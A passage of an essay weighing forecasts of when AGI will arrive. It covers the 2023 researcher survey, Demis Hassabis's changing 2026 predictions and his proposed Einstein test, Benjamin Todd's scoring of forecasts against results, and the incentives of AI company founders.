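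The answers also depended heavily on wording. When the researchers asked some respondents about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50 per cent date was 2116, 69 years later than for tasks, even though the two events are nearly the same, since an occupation consists of tasks. The forecast wait was 17 years when the researchers asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50 per cent, but 34 years when they asked for the chance by given years. Respondents who had taken their first degrees in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others did.

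The survey's questions about particular tasks are easier to check. One concerned a known weakness of AlphaZero, the number of games it needs for training. Respondents estimated when a program could beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players play. They expected six tasks to take more than ten years, and this was not one of them, so they gave it at least an even chance of being feasible by about 2033. The version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days learned from about 45 times as many games as a professional might play in a lifetime. "Feasible" meant that a well-funded laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to, so the lack of such a program would not by itself prove the forecast wrong.

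Researchers were much too cautious about mathematics. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing problem by 2050, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carried a million-dollar prize. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that a similar survey of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

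Grace and colleagues warned that AI researchers know the technology but are not experts in forecasting. Their survey is good evidence of what informed people believed in 2023 and how much they disagreed, but much weaker evidence of when AGI will arrive. The respondents do not have a settled view, since their answer can change by 69 years depending on how the question is worded.

### How Hassabis's dates have changed

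Hassabis has forecast a date for AGI several times, and his dates have recently moved closer. In May 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted him as expecting "very capable, very general systems in the next few years". That forecast was vague enough to cover the language models that followed, whether or not they count as AGI. In 2025 he said there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance of AGI within five to ten years.

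At Davos in January 2026, he still considered existing systems nowhere near AGI, a judgment about their abilities rather than about how long the remaining work would take. That week, in a discussion with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, he said that after AGI arrived "we would be in uncharted territory", according to a World Economic Forum transcript.

He became more specific over the following months. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his forecasts from April, June and October, and Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) gives the one from May:

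| 2026 | Time until AGI | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| April | Very likely within five years | By 2031 |
| May | Four years, or even sooner | By 2030 |
| June | Three to five years, give or take one | 2029–2031 |
| October | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

The forecasts from April to June are all compatible with a date of about 2030, but the October forecast is a real change. The middle of Hassabis's range moved 14 months earlier in four months, from June 2030 to about April 2029.

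Hassabis made the October forecast in an interview with Ben Cohen of The Wall Street Journal, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026). He told Cohen that AGI was coming soon and that he kept moving his expected date closer. He hoped to work out the next level of physics with AGI systems and leading scientists, and thought this should be one of the first uses of AGI.

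His reasons are less clear than his dates. In May, Axios attributed his forecast to growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical approach. 澎湃新闻 linked the October change partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs. That would be a weak reason, because Isomorphic's drug design models are specialised, and even a very successful drug would not show that a system with all human cognitive abilities was two or three years away.

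Hassabis's date is also hard to compare with the survey's because he defines AGI by the cognitive abilities of the human mind, whereas high-level machine intelligence includes physical work. In 2023, researchers expected it to be 17 years before a machine could install the electrical wiring in a new house. Someone could therefore expect AGI, as Hassabis defines it, in 2029 and high-level machine intelligence much later.

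### The Einstein test

Hassabis does not think breadth alone would be enough for AGI. According to InternetUA, he said AGI would have to reason consistently and propose original ideas, unlike current models. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that he again proposed an "Einstein test" for this kind of intelligence.

One version of the test would give a system only the knowledge available in 1901 and see whether it could reach the results Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. This varies Hassabis's proposal about general relativity by using an earlier cut-off. Physicists already know the answer, so they could judge the system's work. The system would have to change the accepted rules, as Einstein did, which AlphaZero never had to do because it found new strategies within rules that people had supplied.

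The test would be difficult to run fairly. Developers would have to remove every trace of later physics from the training data, including modern introductions to old books. They would also have far less text than they use to train current models, so a system might fail for lack of data rather than lack of ability. The wording of the task could also give away one of Einstein's central assumptions, for example by asking what follows if everyone measures the same speed of light.

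Success would be strong evidence that a system could produce original science, but failure would be weaker evidence that it could not, because nearly every physicist working in 1901 would have failed too. The test also covers only part of Hassabis's definition, since a system might rediscover relativity and still be poor at many ordinary tasks.

The 2023 survey included a similar but much easier task, in which an AI system spends time in a virtual world and then writes down the equations that govern it. Researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do this within 12 years.

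### Benjamin Todd's scoring of recent forecasts

In March 2025, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He later compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

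| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
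| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd gave two main reasons for his own errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores grow. A score that rises from 2 to 4 per cent and keeps doubling will reach 64 per cent after four more doublings, but a forecaster who expects a gain of two points each time would predict only 12. The doubling has to stop before the score reaches 100, but a forecaster who starts from a low score can still be wrong by a wide margin.

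If forecasters failed to foresee one general acceleration, they would miss on mathematics, programming and revenue together, so these five errors are weaker evidence of poor judgement than five independent errors would be. Two of the measures are also tests whose answers a computer can check, which suit current AI especially well. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

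*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 and one of the most aggressive forecasts, described AI advancing to superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, calculated that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the step from fully automated programming to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. Before counting any help from AI in doing the research, they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further.

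Some of AlphaZero's critics were also too cautious. According to Todd, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who predicted, in July 2025, that AI would succeed on major mathematical problems. Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus's error does not affect his argument that AlphaZero contained a good deal of built-in structure, because that argument rests on the program's design. But it does suggest that someone who correctly identifies one system's limits can still misjudge how soon other systems will overcome them.

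### The founders' interests

Hassabis knows more about unreleased AI systems than most survey respondents, but he also has much more to gain from what people believe about them. An early date for AGI can attract investors and researchers. Isomorphic Labs raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, the same month he spoke to Axios about AGI in four years or less. The timing does not show that he changed his forecast to raise money, and an early date could hurt his reputation if it proves wrong.

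His interests also conflict. When Google's models were behind its competitors', it would have suited him to emphasise how much work remained. By the time of the October forecast, he had stopped running Google DeepMind day to day, as Nolan reported in August, but he still chairs it and leads Isomorphic.

DeepMind's long-term plan is a less obvious source of bias. In 2025 Hassabis described the company's mission as a 20-year project that was almost exactly on schedule, which would mean finishing in 2030. According to McDowell, he said at Stanford that the plan had broadly gone "unbelievably well". A founder who has worked towards 2030 for most of his career may find evidence for that date more convincing than an outsider would. The October forecast is harder to explain this way, because it gives an earlier date than the plan required.

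Todd's scoring gives a rough way to adjust for optimism. He found that if company leaders said something would happen in six months, a good forecast was six to 18 months. The same ratio would turn Hassabis's two to three years into a range from late 2028 to late 2035. The rule comes from short-term forecasts of measurable progress, so it may not work for AGI, which people define in different ways. But adjusting founders' dates this way uses the evidence better than accepting them unchanged or dismissing them because founders have something to sell.

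澎湃新闻 reports that Hassabis told The Wall Street Journal that governments should not rush to legislate before people understand the technology well enough, because he considers bad regulation worse than none. Such laws would restrict the company he chairs, so he has an interest in that conclusion, although it may still be correct. But if his forecast is right and AGI is only two or three years away, a government that waits until it understands the technology well may not have time to pass a law before AGI arrives.
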